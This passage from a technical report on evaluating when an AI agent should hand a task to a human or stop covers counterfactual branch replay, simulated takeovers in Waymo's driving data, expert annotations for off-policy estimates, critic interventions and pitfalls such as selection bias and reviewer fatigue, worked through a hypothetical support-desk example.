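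Using the handoff score instead of failure as the label removes about four fifths of the regret in the main runs. The difference between the two scores does worse than the handoff score alone. It would be enough to choose between two agents, but the rule can also stop. If both agents are likely to fail, the difference is near zero, and a rule based only on the difference can't identify stopping as the best option.

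These numbers come from a favourable setting. The expert was the environment's built-in planner, an idealised stand-in for a human. When the expert could take only two or three steps, the predictor that learned both scores was the only one that still beat the failure predictor. Gains from branching were also much smaller on other tasks. A controller that used the full set of features cut regret, compared with routing on failure risk, by 0.396 on the main household tasks but by 0.076 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments. On two question-answering benchmarks, where the intervention was the same model checking its own answer, the reductions were 0.029 and 0.019, and the 0.019 reduction was not distinguishable from zero.

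### Noise and cost in replayed branches

Running a branch once shows only one possible outcome. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by rerunning the continuation and the handoff five times from 72 decision points in each of the two simulated environments. The best action changed at 4.2% of the points in ALFWorld and 8.3% in ScienceWorld, mostly where the options were nearly equal. The estimated reduction in regret changed by only 0.001.

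Support tickets would probably be noisier. If an evaluator could replay an off-track ticket once with each agent, only the human would succeed 36% of the time, only the machine would succeed 6% of the time, and the two would tie 58% of the time. Averaging over many tickets would still give the correct 30-point effect, but the evaluator would learn little about any one ticket from a single pair of replays.

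Noise also inflates regret. Always using a human, the better agent, succeeds on 40% of off-track tickets, but the better of the two runs would succeed on 46%, so even this rule would appear to lose 6 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on differences in regret between rules tested on the same branches, where the excess cancels.

Running both branches takes about twice as long as running the continuation alone (2.08 times in ALFWorld). An evaluator can save much of this time by branching only where the outcome is hard to predict. In a separate suite with four options, including a handoff to GPT-5.4, full branching required 480 additional runs. Choosing a quarter of these by the predictor's uncertainty kept 92% of the gain over the failure-risk rule, compared with 79% for a random quarter. With a tenth of the runs, the figures were 76% and 61%. The full gain is somewhat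 overstated because the failure-risk rule could not choose the option to let the same model plan again.

### From replayed branches to a live test

A rule that scores well on saved decision points may do worse once its own choices determine which situations come up. Zhang and colleagues therefore froze their controllers and ran them on 300 new household tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the agent that takes over, again in place of a human:

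| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Stopped early | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent alone | 0% | 24% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Hand off on failure risk | 48% | 37% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on branches | 35% | 45% | 28% | 0.020 |
| Stop after one step | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on branches succeeded more often than the failure-risk rule and handed off less often. Its average score was 0.166 higher, and it was ahead in all six groups of 50 tasks. The 95% interval, from 0.153 to 0.176, reflects variation among only those six groups. The controller beat giving up after one step by only 0.030, because under this scoring a failure subtracts as much as a success adds, and GPT-5.4 failed 60% of the tasks when it always took over. Zhang and colleagues did not test a controller that could only continue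 or stop, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better handoffs and how much from better decisions about when to stop.

Replay is more limited when a person takes over the task, because someone who has already worked on it remembers it and can't repeat it from a clean start. A second person could take the next run, but then differences between people get mixed with chance. The environment must also return to exactly the same state. This is nearly possible in software work, where a team can restore a project's files and give the same half-finished change to a machine and a developer. It isn't possible with real customers in customer support, and a replay with simulated customers only measures how the machine performs with simulated customers. Discarding replays that don't match the original run can further limit the results to tasks that happen to be repeatable.

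### Simulating what the machine would have done

Car makers had to deal with missing machine outcomes early, because a test driver who grabs the wheel hides the outcome that the test was meant to reveal. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reported how the company Waymo filled the gap for its automated cars around Phoenix, Arizona. The data cover 6.1 million miles, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. For each takeover, which they call a disengagement, the procedure was:

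1. Start a simulation from the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, and feed the recorded sensor data to the driving software.
2. Use the software version that was in the car at the time. A newer version would already include lessons from the same takeovers, so its results would look too good.
3. Check whether the car's simulated path overlaps the recorded path of any other road user.
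4. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and check again.
5. If contact remains, estimate its severity from the speed and angle.

Step 4 is necessary because the other road users in the log were reacting to the human driver. In Schwall and colleagues' example, the car slows for a pedestrian who has no intention of crossing, and the operator takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the simulation, the operator doesn't take over and the car slows down. If the car behind follows its recorded path, it hits the first car from behind, whereas a real driver would most likely have slowed too.

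The report counts 47 contacts of any kind, including a pedestrian who walked into a stationary car. Of these, 18 happened and 29 are simulated. The simulated ones are 27 contacts that followed a takeover only in simulation, and two real contacts that would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. Eight of the 47 were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those are simulated. Without the simulations, the evaluator would have seen only 20 contacts and would have greatly overestimated how safe the software was without an operator.

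By the same figures, counting every takeover as an avoided collision would overstate the operators' effect more than a thousandfold. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so there must have been well over 27,000 takeovers for any reason, and 27 of them prevented a contact.

The method simulates only one outcome for each takeover, though others were possible. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used models that always produce the same response to the same event, but they note that real reaction times vary enough to decide whether a collision occurs. At 40 miles per hour, a driver who reacts half a second later travels about 9 metres further before responding. Some results also depend on a judgement about a particular person. In the only head-on case, a car was travelling the wrong way at night, and the researchers assumed that its driver would not have swerved, because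 the circumstances suggested severe impairment or fatigue. Outsiders can't rerun the counts, because the models of human behaviour are Waymo's own. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company did not base a decision on simulation or real driving alone. Waymo also used closed test tracks to check that the simulated car braked like the real one.

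The 2020 figures describe software from 2019 and are of little use for judging current cars, but the procedure is still a useful model. Its strength was that it simulated only a short time span, since it is usually clear within a few seconds of a takeover whether a collision will occur. The closed-loop driving tests described at the start of this report simulate whole drives, so the behaviour of other road users has to stay realistic for much longer.

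A support desk would need to simulate the rest of a conversation, using a language model for the customer's replies, as in Sawarni and colleagues' retail test. The customer's mood, patience and willingness to accept an answer all affect the outcome, so a small error in the simulated customer could grow with every message.

The desk can at least test its simulator on tickets whose outcome it knows. The machine kept 770 off-track tickets and solved 10% of them. If the evaluator restarts those tickets in simulation from the same point and the machine solves 20%, the simulated customers are too easy to satisfy. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate on the tickets that humans took, especially if operators chose them for reasons missing from the log, because the simulator doesn't account for those reasons.

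### Asking experts about the untaken branch

People who know the task can often say what would probably have happened if the other agent had acted. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, developed a way to combine logged data with such judgements, which they call *counterfactual annotations*. They intend it as a step between evaluating a policy from logged data alone and trying it out. In their medical example, a clinician reads a patient's history and estimates how the patient would have done under a different treatment.

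Adding the annotations to the log as extra records biases the estimate, even when every annotation is correct. Suppose the support desk wants to estimate the value of using a human from the start. Experts annotate the 2,000 difficult tickets that the machine started, and correctly estimate that humans would succeed on 60% of them. The enlarged log has 12,000 records, and half of them are difficult tickets, compared with 40% of real tickets. Weighting would then give an estimate of 77.5% instead of the true 81.0%.

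Tang and Wiens avoid this by giving each ticket a total weight of 1, which it divides between its real outcome and its annotation. An annotated ticket therefore counts no more than any other. The method also replaces the switch probability with the chance that the combined data contain information about an agent, whether from a recorded outcome or from an annotation. If every decision has an annotation and the weight is split equally, the estimate for a single decision becomes very simple. With *d* for the agent who acted, *d*′ for the other one and *g* for the annotation, each ticket contributes

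*π*(*d* | *h*) · *Y* + *π*(*d*′ | *h*) · *g*

The estimate uses the real outcome when the target policy agrees with the log and the expert's judgement otherwise. This avoids large weights, so the estimate is much less noisy.

The method needs annotations that are right on average. This is demanding for tasks with several steps, because each annotation must be the expected final outcome if the other agent takes this step *and the target policy makes every later switch*. A new target policy therefore needs new annotations. Tang and Wiens also tried asking annotators an easier question, what would have happened if current practice had continued after this step, and corrected for the difference with a model fitted to the log.

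They tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment, where the true value of each policy is available, with 50 data sets of 1,000 patients each:

| Estimate | Typical error | Rank correlation with the true values | Correct on whether a policy beats the current one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting without annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Perfect annotations added as extra records | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
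| Perfect annotations with divided weights | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Annotations that assume current practice continues | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| The same, with a correction from the log | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

The rewards ranged from −1 to 1. Even perfect annotations made the ranking of policies almost worthless when they were added as extra records. With divided weights, annotations that answered the easier question still improved on weighting alone. Large random errors in the annotations did little damage, and predicting missing annotations from the others helped.

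The simulator, rather than experts, supplied the annotations in these tests. The tests therefore show how the method performs with annotations of a given quality, but not how good annotations from clinicians or support staff would be. Tang and Wiens leave that to future experiments with people. They also recommend asking for annotations only after a policy has passed every check on existing data, because experts' time is expensive. At two minutes each, annotating all 17,400 switching decisions in the support desk's log would take 580 hours, while annotating a random sample of 300 on-track tickets would take 10 hours.

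### When the experts are wrong

Staff may well overestimate how often they would have rescued a ticket. With divided weights, the more real evidence the log has, the less this error affects the estimate. Suppose staff predict that a human would have solved 60% of the off-track tickets the machine kept, when the true figure is 40%. Half of the off-track tickets did go to a human, so if humans solved 40% of those, the estimate for human success on this group is 50%, which is too high by half the staff's error. On-track tickets never went to a human, so their estimate would contain the whole error.

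In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for a safer way to use annotations of unknown quality in single decisions. They started from the doubly robust estimate described earlier, which combines an outcome model with a correction from real outcomes. Annotations can help fit the model, supplement the real outcomes in the correction, or both. When annotations are biased, the estimate remains unbiased only if they are used solely to fit the model, because the real outcomes then correct the errors that the annotations introduce into the model.

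On the off-track tickets, a model fitted to the 770 real human outcomes (40%) and the 770 annotations (60%) would predict 50%. The real outcomes are 10 points lower, so a correction that uses only them brings the estimate back to 40%. If the correction also uses the annotations, the estimate stays at 50%.

Mandyam and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a health app and of sepsis treatment, where systematic errors in the annotations did far more harm than random ones. They also tested the methods on hospital records of patients who received potassium, using patients without kidney disease to estimate how well the doses given to patients with kidney disease work. Instead of clinicians, OpenAI's language model o1 supplied the annotations by predicting each patient's potassium level after a different dose. With 100 annotations, the version that used them only in the model had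 the smallest error of the methods tested, and Tang and Wiens's method had the largest. Adding annotations improved the model-only version at first and then made no difference, while the versions that used them in the correction kept a high error.

The guarantee depends on overlap and on correct switch probabilities. For the support desk's on-track tickets, the estimate would come entirely from the experts' annotations. Annotations are therefore riskiest where the log has no evidence.

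Two inexpensive precautions help. The desk can mix tickets with known outcomes into the annotators' pile, with the outcomes hidden. If annotators predict 60% success on the off-track tickets that humans took over, and the actual rate was 40%, the evaluator should be wary of their predictions for other tickets too. The desk can also randomise who handles a small share of the tickets that the log doesn't cover, which restores overlap and gives the correction real outcomes to use. The 293 random handoffs of on-track tickets would be enough to expose a large error in the annotators' predictions. Good annotations could also make the estimate from those 293 tickets more precise, but only if annotators can tell which tickets a human would fail on. Predicting the same average success rate for every ticket would add nothing to the 293 outcomes.

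## How the value of deferral gets overstated

We have already seen three overstatements in the support desk example. Counting every rescue as a gain inflates a true gain of 4.3 points to 20.8. Using a single success rate for all human work adds 5.6 points to the estimated value of the off-track policy. Takeovers can also look twice as useful as they are when operators take over the most recoverable tickets. Other errors can remain even with a correct estimator, because they come from what the evaluator predicts, selects, assumes or leaves out.

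### Predicting failure well

Being able to predict which tasks the machine will fail does not show that stepping in on those tasks will help. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The Intervention Paradox*, using a *critic*, a small language model that reads an agent's work so far and predicts whether the task will fail. On tasks it had not seen, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (a rollback) or added a warning to its context. No human took part and the same agent stayed in control, so the experiment is only an analogy for handoffs.

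Running each task with and without the critic gives four possible results:

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | Lost either way | Recovery |
| **Succeeds alone** | Disruption | Solved either way |

Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention recovers, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate changes by

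*p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

which is positive when *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*). On the support desk, if the human and the machine succeed independently on off-track tickets, the off-track policy recovers 936 tickets and disrupts 156 that the machine would have solved. That makes *r* 34.5% and *d* 2.1%, so the policy helps if the machine fails more than 5.8% of tickets, and it fails 27.1%. The critic's accuracy does not appear in the formula. It matters only through *r* and *d*, which also depend on what happens after the intervention.

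Vasudev and colleagues tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts), GAIA (assistant tasks with web search and other tools) and ALFWorld. Each agent ran with four variants: rollback or warning, with or without recalibrated risk scores. The changes below come from the success rates in the paper's results table:

| Test | Agent | Success alone | Best variant | Worst variant |
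|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 points | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

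Even the best variants ranged from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 2.8. On HotPotQA, the critic was little better than chance at choosing when to intervene. With Qwen-3-8B, success was 51% with the critic's interventions, 49% with random interventions at the same rate, and 57% for the agent alone. Perfect prediction would not have helped much either, since intervening only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail raised success by 4.0 to 7.7 points.

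The harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. In one case it gave the correct year immediately, but after three interventions it searched at length and returned a wrong one. MiniMax-M2.1 failed to give any answer on 46.1% of HotPotQA tasks with the critic and on 3.3% without it. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against early interventions, but the advice may not transfer to other tasks. On ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B scored 4.3% with rollbacks restricted to later steps, compared with 5.8% on its own.

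One recommendation is to run a pilot of about 50 tasks, with and without the intervention, before any deployment. The intervention passes if the baseline failure rate *p* exceeds *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failing runs it recovers and *d* is the share of succeeding runs it disrupts. This is the same as requiring more recoveries than disruptions. On ALFWorld, the pilot for Qwen-3-8B gave *p* = 89%, *r* = 12% and *d* = 56%, so the threshold was 82% and the intervention passed. Those percentages fit 150 runs with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions, but an intervention with no effect would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in nine. A pilot this small can detect a loss of 25 points, but it can't confirm a gain of 3.

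*Agents' Last Doubt* found a similar gap after training a controller on replayed branches. The controller chose better interventions at saved decision points, but letting it intervene continuously lowered the agent's score on whole tasks. A rule that returned control to the agent after three repeated choices improved results on average. Evaluators can test for this kind of error by running whole tasks under both policies and, as a control, with random interventions at the same rate.

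### Picking the winner on the log that scored it

An evaluator with a risk score and a log will usually try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest estimated value. Every estimate contains random error, and the highest one tends to have a positive error. If 20 policies have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.87 standard errors on average.

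With 10,000 tickets, plain weighting has a standard error of 0.82 points for the support desk's off-track policy, so the inflation would be 1.5 points. With 1,000 tickets it would be 4.8 points, more than the gain from the desk's current deferrals. Neighbouring thresholds treat most tickets alike, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. If every pair had a correlation of 0.75, it would be 0.93 standard errors. But evaluators rarely vary only the threshold, and five thresholds, two risk scores and two estimators already make 20 candidates.

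The critic experiments show how noisy a threshold search can be. Across six thresholds on HotPotQA, success ranged from 43% to 54% with no clear pattern. The 0.6 threshold scored 51% in that search and 54.7% in the main experiment, a larger difference than that between the two best thresholds. Rollbacks had the largest gain in the ALFWorld pilot, 4.7 points, but gained only 1.1 or 2.1 points on all 202 tasks. The paper's text repeats the 4.7-point gain for the full evaluation, but its results table contradicts this.

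The remedy is to choose the policy on one part of the log and score it on another. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for AI systems that audit patient records. Each system answers a question, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states its confidence. An oversight policy accepts confident answers and sends the rest to a clinician. The procedure has four steps:

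1. Split the 750 cases at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the cheapest threshold whose estimated success rate is at least 5 points above the target.
3. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the second half.
4. Approve the policy only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the target.

A policy that fails step 4 cannot be retuned on the same cases, because they would then no longer be held out. The extra 5 points allow for selection bias as well as sampling error in the second half. Scoring on half of the support desk's log would raise the standard error from 0.82 to about 1.16 points, a modest loss of precision in exchange for removing the inflation.

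To choose between estimators, Cief and colleagues use another precaution from supervised learning, the *one standard error rule*. The original rule is to pick the simplest model whose performance is within one standard error of the best. A desk could adapt it by picking the threshold with the fewest handoffs among those within one standard error of the best score. This makes it less likely that the desk picks a threshold that scored well by luck, but the chosen threshold still needs to be scored on held-out data.

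Chatrath and colleagues can test every threshold on saved runs because the clinician reviews an answer only after the AI system has finished. When a handoff happens during a task, changing the threshold changes what follows, so they say that the evaluator must run or simulate each policy. Sweeping thresholds over finished tickets is therefore an error, even when half the tickets are held out, because it assumes that the rest of each conversation would have stayed the same.

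### An expert who never existed

Evaluators often lack outcomes for the human, so they assume them. Chatrath and colleagues assume that the clinician resolves 90% of the cases sent for review. The system's success rate is then the share of cases accepted times the machine's success rate on them, plus the share reviewed times 90%. GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases to qualify at a target of 76%, so a 10-point error in the assumption would move its result by 3.9 points. That is more than the 3.2-point gap between the target and its accuracy without any review, 72.8%.

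The assumption also doesn't account for the unusual set of cases that a policy sends to people. Chatrath and colleagues warn that human success may vary with the policy, since more selective policies may send people harder cases.

If we assume the expert at the support desk solves every off-track ticket, the off-track policy appears to gain 23.4 points over the machine alone, three times its true gain of 7.8. Zhang and colleagues found similar inflation on school mathematics problems. When they replaced a model's check of its own work with the correct answer, the measured gain from better routing rose from 0.028 to 0.127.

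An evaluator can show how much a policy's result depends on human success by reporting a *break-even* success rate, as Chatrath and colleagues do. This is the lowest human success rate at which the policy still qualifies. For the off-track policy to match the desk's current 77.2%, humans must solve at least 27% of the off-track tickets. The logged rate is 40%, from 770 takeovers, and its one-sided 95% lower bound is about 37%, so random error alone is unlikely to put the true rate below 27%. The rate under the policy could still be that low if takeovers happened for reasons the log doesn't record, or if staff change how they work.

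### Handoffs that come late

A human can take over a ticket at step 5 only if the ticket is still open at step 5. Tickets that ended earlier never had that chance, and comparing them with late handoffs mixes the effect of the handoff with the effect of lasting that long. Consider a different desk, where the machine starts 1,000 tickets and a coin toss at step 2 decides who finishes those that are still open:

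| Ticket | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gives up before step 2 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Still open, machine finishes | 350 | 210 | 60% |
| Still open, human finishes | 350 | 210 | 60% |

The handoff has no effect in this example, but tickets without one succeed 210 times out of 650, or 32.3%, so handoffs appear to raise the success rate by 27.7 points. If the 300 early tickets had ended because the machine solved them at once, the rate without a handoff would be 78.5%, and handoffs would appear to lower the success rate by 18.5 points. Whether the comparison overstates or understates the value of handoffs therefore depends on why tickets end early.

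A correct comparison includes only tickets that were open at the moment of the decision and follows both groups from that moment. To check an analysis, the evaluator can randomly pick tickets that the machine kept and that were still open at step 2, label them as handoffs, and rerun the analysis. If these pretend handoffs appear to help, the apparent benefit comes from selecting tickets that stayed open until step 2.

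### Staff who are not free

The off-track policy needs 2,600 handoffs, and the desk's staff may not be able to take them all in time. Staff took 3,370 handoffs in the log, but 2,600 of those 3,370 were new tickets that could wait a while, and a customer in the middle of a failing conversation may not wait. If staff can take only a random half of the off-track tickets and the machine finishes the others, the gain over the machine alone falls from 7.8 to 3.9 points. If the others wait for a human until the customer gives up, the desk also loses the 10% of them that the machine would have solved, and the gain falls to 2.6 points.

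Off-policy estimates miss this because they assume no interference between tickets, whereas every handoff uses time that another customer might have needed.

A small live trial can also miss the delays that a full rollout would cause. If the desk applies the off-track policy to 10% of tickets, it needs about 260 handoffs, which staff can answer quickly. A full rollout would bring ten times as many. In a shared queue, the trial tickets may also delay help for tickets under the old policy, which makes the new policy look better by comparison. The desk can avoid both problems by randomising whole days or separate teams and running the new policy at full load on the days or teams assigned to it. Before that, the evaluator can replay the times when logged tickets went off track against the staff rota and count how often someone would have been free.

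Tired staff may also do worse work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who checks risky actions proposed by a coding agent. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each extra review, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a set of 125 actions, reviewing every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while reviewing 64% of the actions let through 42%. With a capacity of 50, full review let through 39% of the dangerous actions, and the best policy, which reviewed 72% of all actions, let through 22%.

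Turan acknowledges that the curve follows directly from the assumed fatigue, so it shows only what could happen. At the support desk, if taking all 2,600 tickets reduced staff success on them from 40% to 25%, the gain would be 3.9 points, the same as if staff could take only half of the tickets.

### Staff who work differently

Even without a shortage, a new policy changes the work people receive. In the log, takeovers made up 770 of the 3,370 tickets that staff handled, or 23%. Under the off-track policy, every ticket they handled would be a takeover. The 40% success rate comes from people who spent most of their time on tickets they had started themselves. Someone who spends the whole day with frustrated customers may become less patient or better at calming them down. If success fell to 30%, the policy's gain would shrink from 7.8 to 5.2 points, and if it rose to 50%, the gain would grow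 to 10.4.

The usual estimators cannot represent a change in how experts behave when a system defers to them. Joshi and colleagues explicitly assume that the expert then follows the recorded policy exactly, although they say their method could allow for uncertainty about what experts do. Recent experiments on oversight do not settle how large the change is, because none of them observed staff at work. Chatrath and colleagues assume their clinicians' success rate, Turan uses a formula in place of a reviewer, and the interventions of Vasudev and colleagues involve no people.

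A desk can look for the effect in its own log by comparing takeover success on shifts with many and few takeovers, though busy shifts may also have harder tickets. A better test is to give one team the full new workload for several weeks, because a change in habits may not appear in the first few days.

### The human as the answer key

Some evaluations count the machine as correct when it agrees with a human. This makes the human right by definition, so deferral can never lower measured accuracy. Suppose staff classify customer complaints into two categories and are right 85% of the time, while the machine is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The machine agrees with staff on 78% of complaints. An evaluator who uses the staff's labels as the truth would conclude that deferring every complaint raises accuracy by 22 percentage points, when it actually lowers accuracy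 by 5.

The same error can be harder to notice when the two agents are judged by different standards, as when staff mark their own tickets as solved but customers rate the machine's.

The evaluator can test for this by having a second person label a sample of the same complaints without seeing the first label. Two people who are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on only 74.5% of complaints, which is less often than the machine agrees with either of them. In that case, the labels cannot support the claim that humans are better. Judging both agents by an outcome that neither controls, such as whether the customer writes again within two weeks, is safer still.

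### Costs left out

Success rates alone overstate the value of deferral because they leave out the cost of human help. Among the systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy on their own (72.8% and 72.5%). To qualify at the same target, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews for every 1,000 cases. Their cost formula also includes the machine's cost on every case, since the machine has already done its work when the human receives the answer.

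Monitoring is easy to overlook because the log doesn't record it as a handoff. If operators have to watch conversations to notice when they go off track, they spend time on all 10,000 tickets. Suppose we deduct 0.1 of a success for each handoff and 0.05 for each ticket watched. The off-track policy's gain of 7.8 points then falls by 2.6 points for handoffs and 5.0 for monitoring, leaving 0.2 points.

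Another missing cost is the best alternative use of the money. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues found that perfectly aimed interventions gained 4.0 to 7.7 points, while running the agent twice and always picking the better result gained 6.7 to 11.0. Both are unrealistic ideals. A support desk can't run a conversation twice, but it could spend the same budget on a better machine or clearer help pages. An evaluation can test for overstatement by listing every paid minute and model call that the policy adds, and comparing the result with at least one alternative of equal cost.

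### Errors that make deferral look worse

Other mistakes understate the value of deferral, and an evaluator who corrects only for optimism may reject a useful policy:

| Error | Effect at the support desk | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing handed-off tickets with all others | A gain of 4.3 points looks like a loss of 23 | Compare tickets with the same history at the same decision |
| Capping large weights | The off-track policy scores 76.5% instead of 80.7% | Repeat the estimate with several caps |
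| Analysing a trial by the agent drawn when staff override one draw in five | A 30-point effect looks like 18 | Record the draw, the agent who acted and every override |
| Counting all failures alike | A takeover that prevents a serious mistake counts the same as one that prevents a minor one | Weight failures by their consequences |

Treating all failures as equally serious can cause a large error. Suppose one in ten of the machine's failures on off-track tickets is serious enough to count as ten ordinary failures, and human failures are never that serious. The machine's average loss on an off-track ticket is then 1.71 ordinary failures and the human's is 0.60. A takeover therefore reduces the average loss by 1.11, compared with the 0.30 estimated from success rates alone. Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation set a limit on serious losses in addition to its target for average success.

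Evaluations can also end too early. Staff may need several weeks to learn to take over a conversation well, and the benefit of properly solving a problem may appear only when the customer doesn't come back.

### A checklist before deciding

An organisation should work through these checks before it changes its switching policy, and fix in advance what result would stop it.

1. *Reproduce the known value.* Use the outcome model or simulator to estimate the value of the logging policy, which the log shows to be 77.2% with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Check each kind of decision separately, because a model with one success rate for all human work gets the total right and takeovers wrong. Plain weighting passes automatically, since every weight is 1. Sawarni and colleagues add a caution about their own models: a good fit when later interventions are random would not show that the model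 is right for other continuation policies.
2. *Predict a later period.* Fit everything on the spring log and forecast the summer, ideally across a change of rule. If the forecast is 77.2% and the summer result is 74%, the gap is about five standard errors with 10,000 tickets in each season. The tickets, the staff or the machine have then probably changed, and an estimate for a new policy would inherit the problem.
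3. *Compare estimators.* Run weighting, an outcome model and a doubly robust estimate on the held-out part of the log. Find the reason for any disagreement larger than their random errors before choosing one, and never choose the one with the highest answer.
4. *Report the strength of the evidence.* For the off-track policy, this means the effective sample size (5,170), the sum of the weights, the range that allows for unrecorded reasons (78.1% to 84.6% for a factor of 2) and the factor that would remove the improvement over the current policy (about 3). Add the break-even human success rate and the number of staff that the policy assumes.
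5. *Confirm with a staged, randomised rollout.* Start with a small random share of eligible tickets, to catch large losses and practical faults. Then randomise whole days or teams at full load. Detecting the expected improvement from 77.2% to 80.7% takes about 2,150 tickets in each arm with 80% power, and detecting half of it takes about 8,900. Randomising by day needs more, because tickets on the same day share staff and conditions, so the analysis has to treat the day as the unit.

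After the rollout, the desk can keep a small random share of tickets under the old policy to check whether the gain lasts. According to Chatrath and colleagues, a new price for human time or a new target requires only recalculating from the saved results, but a new version of the machine or a different mix of cases requires rerunning the evaluation.
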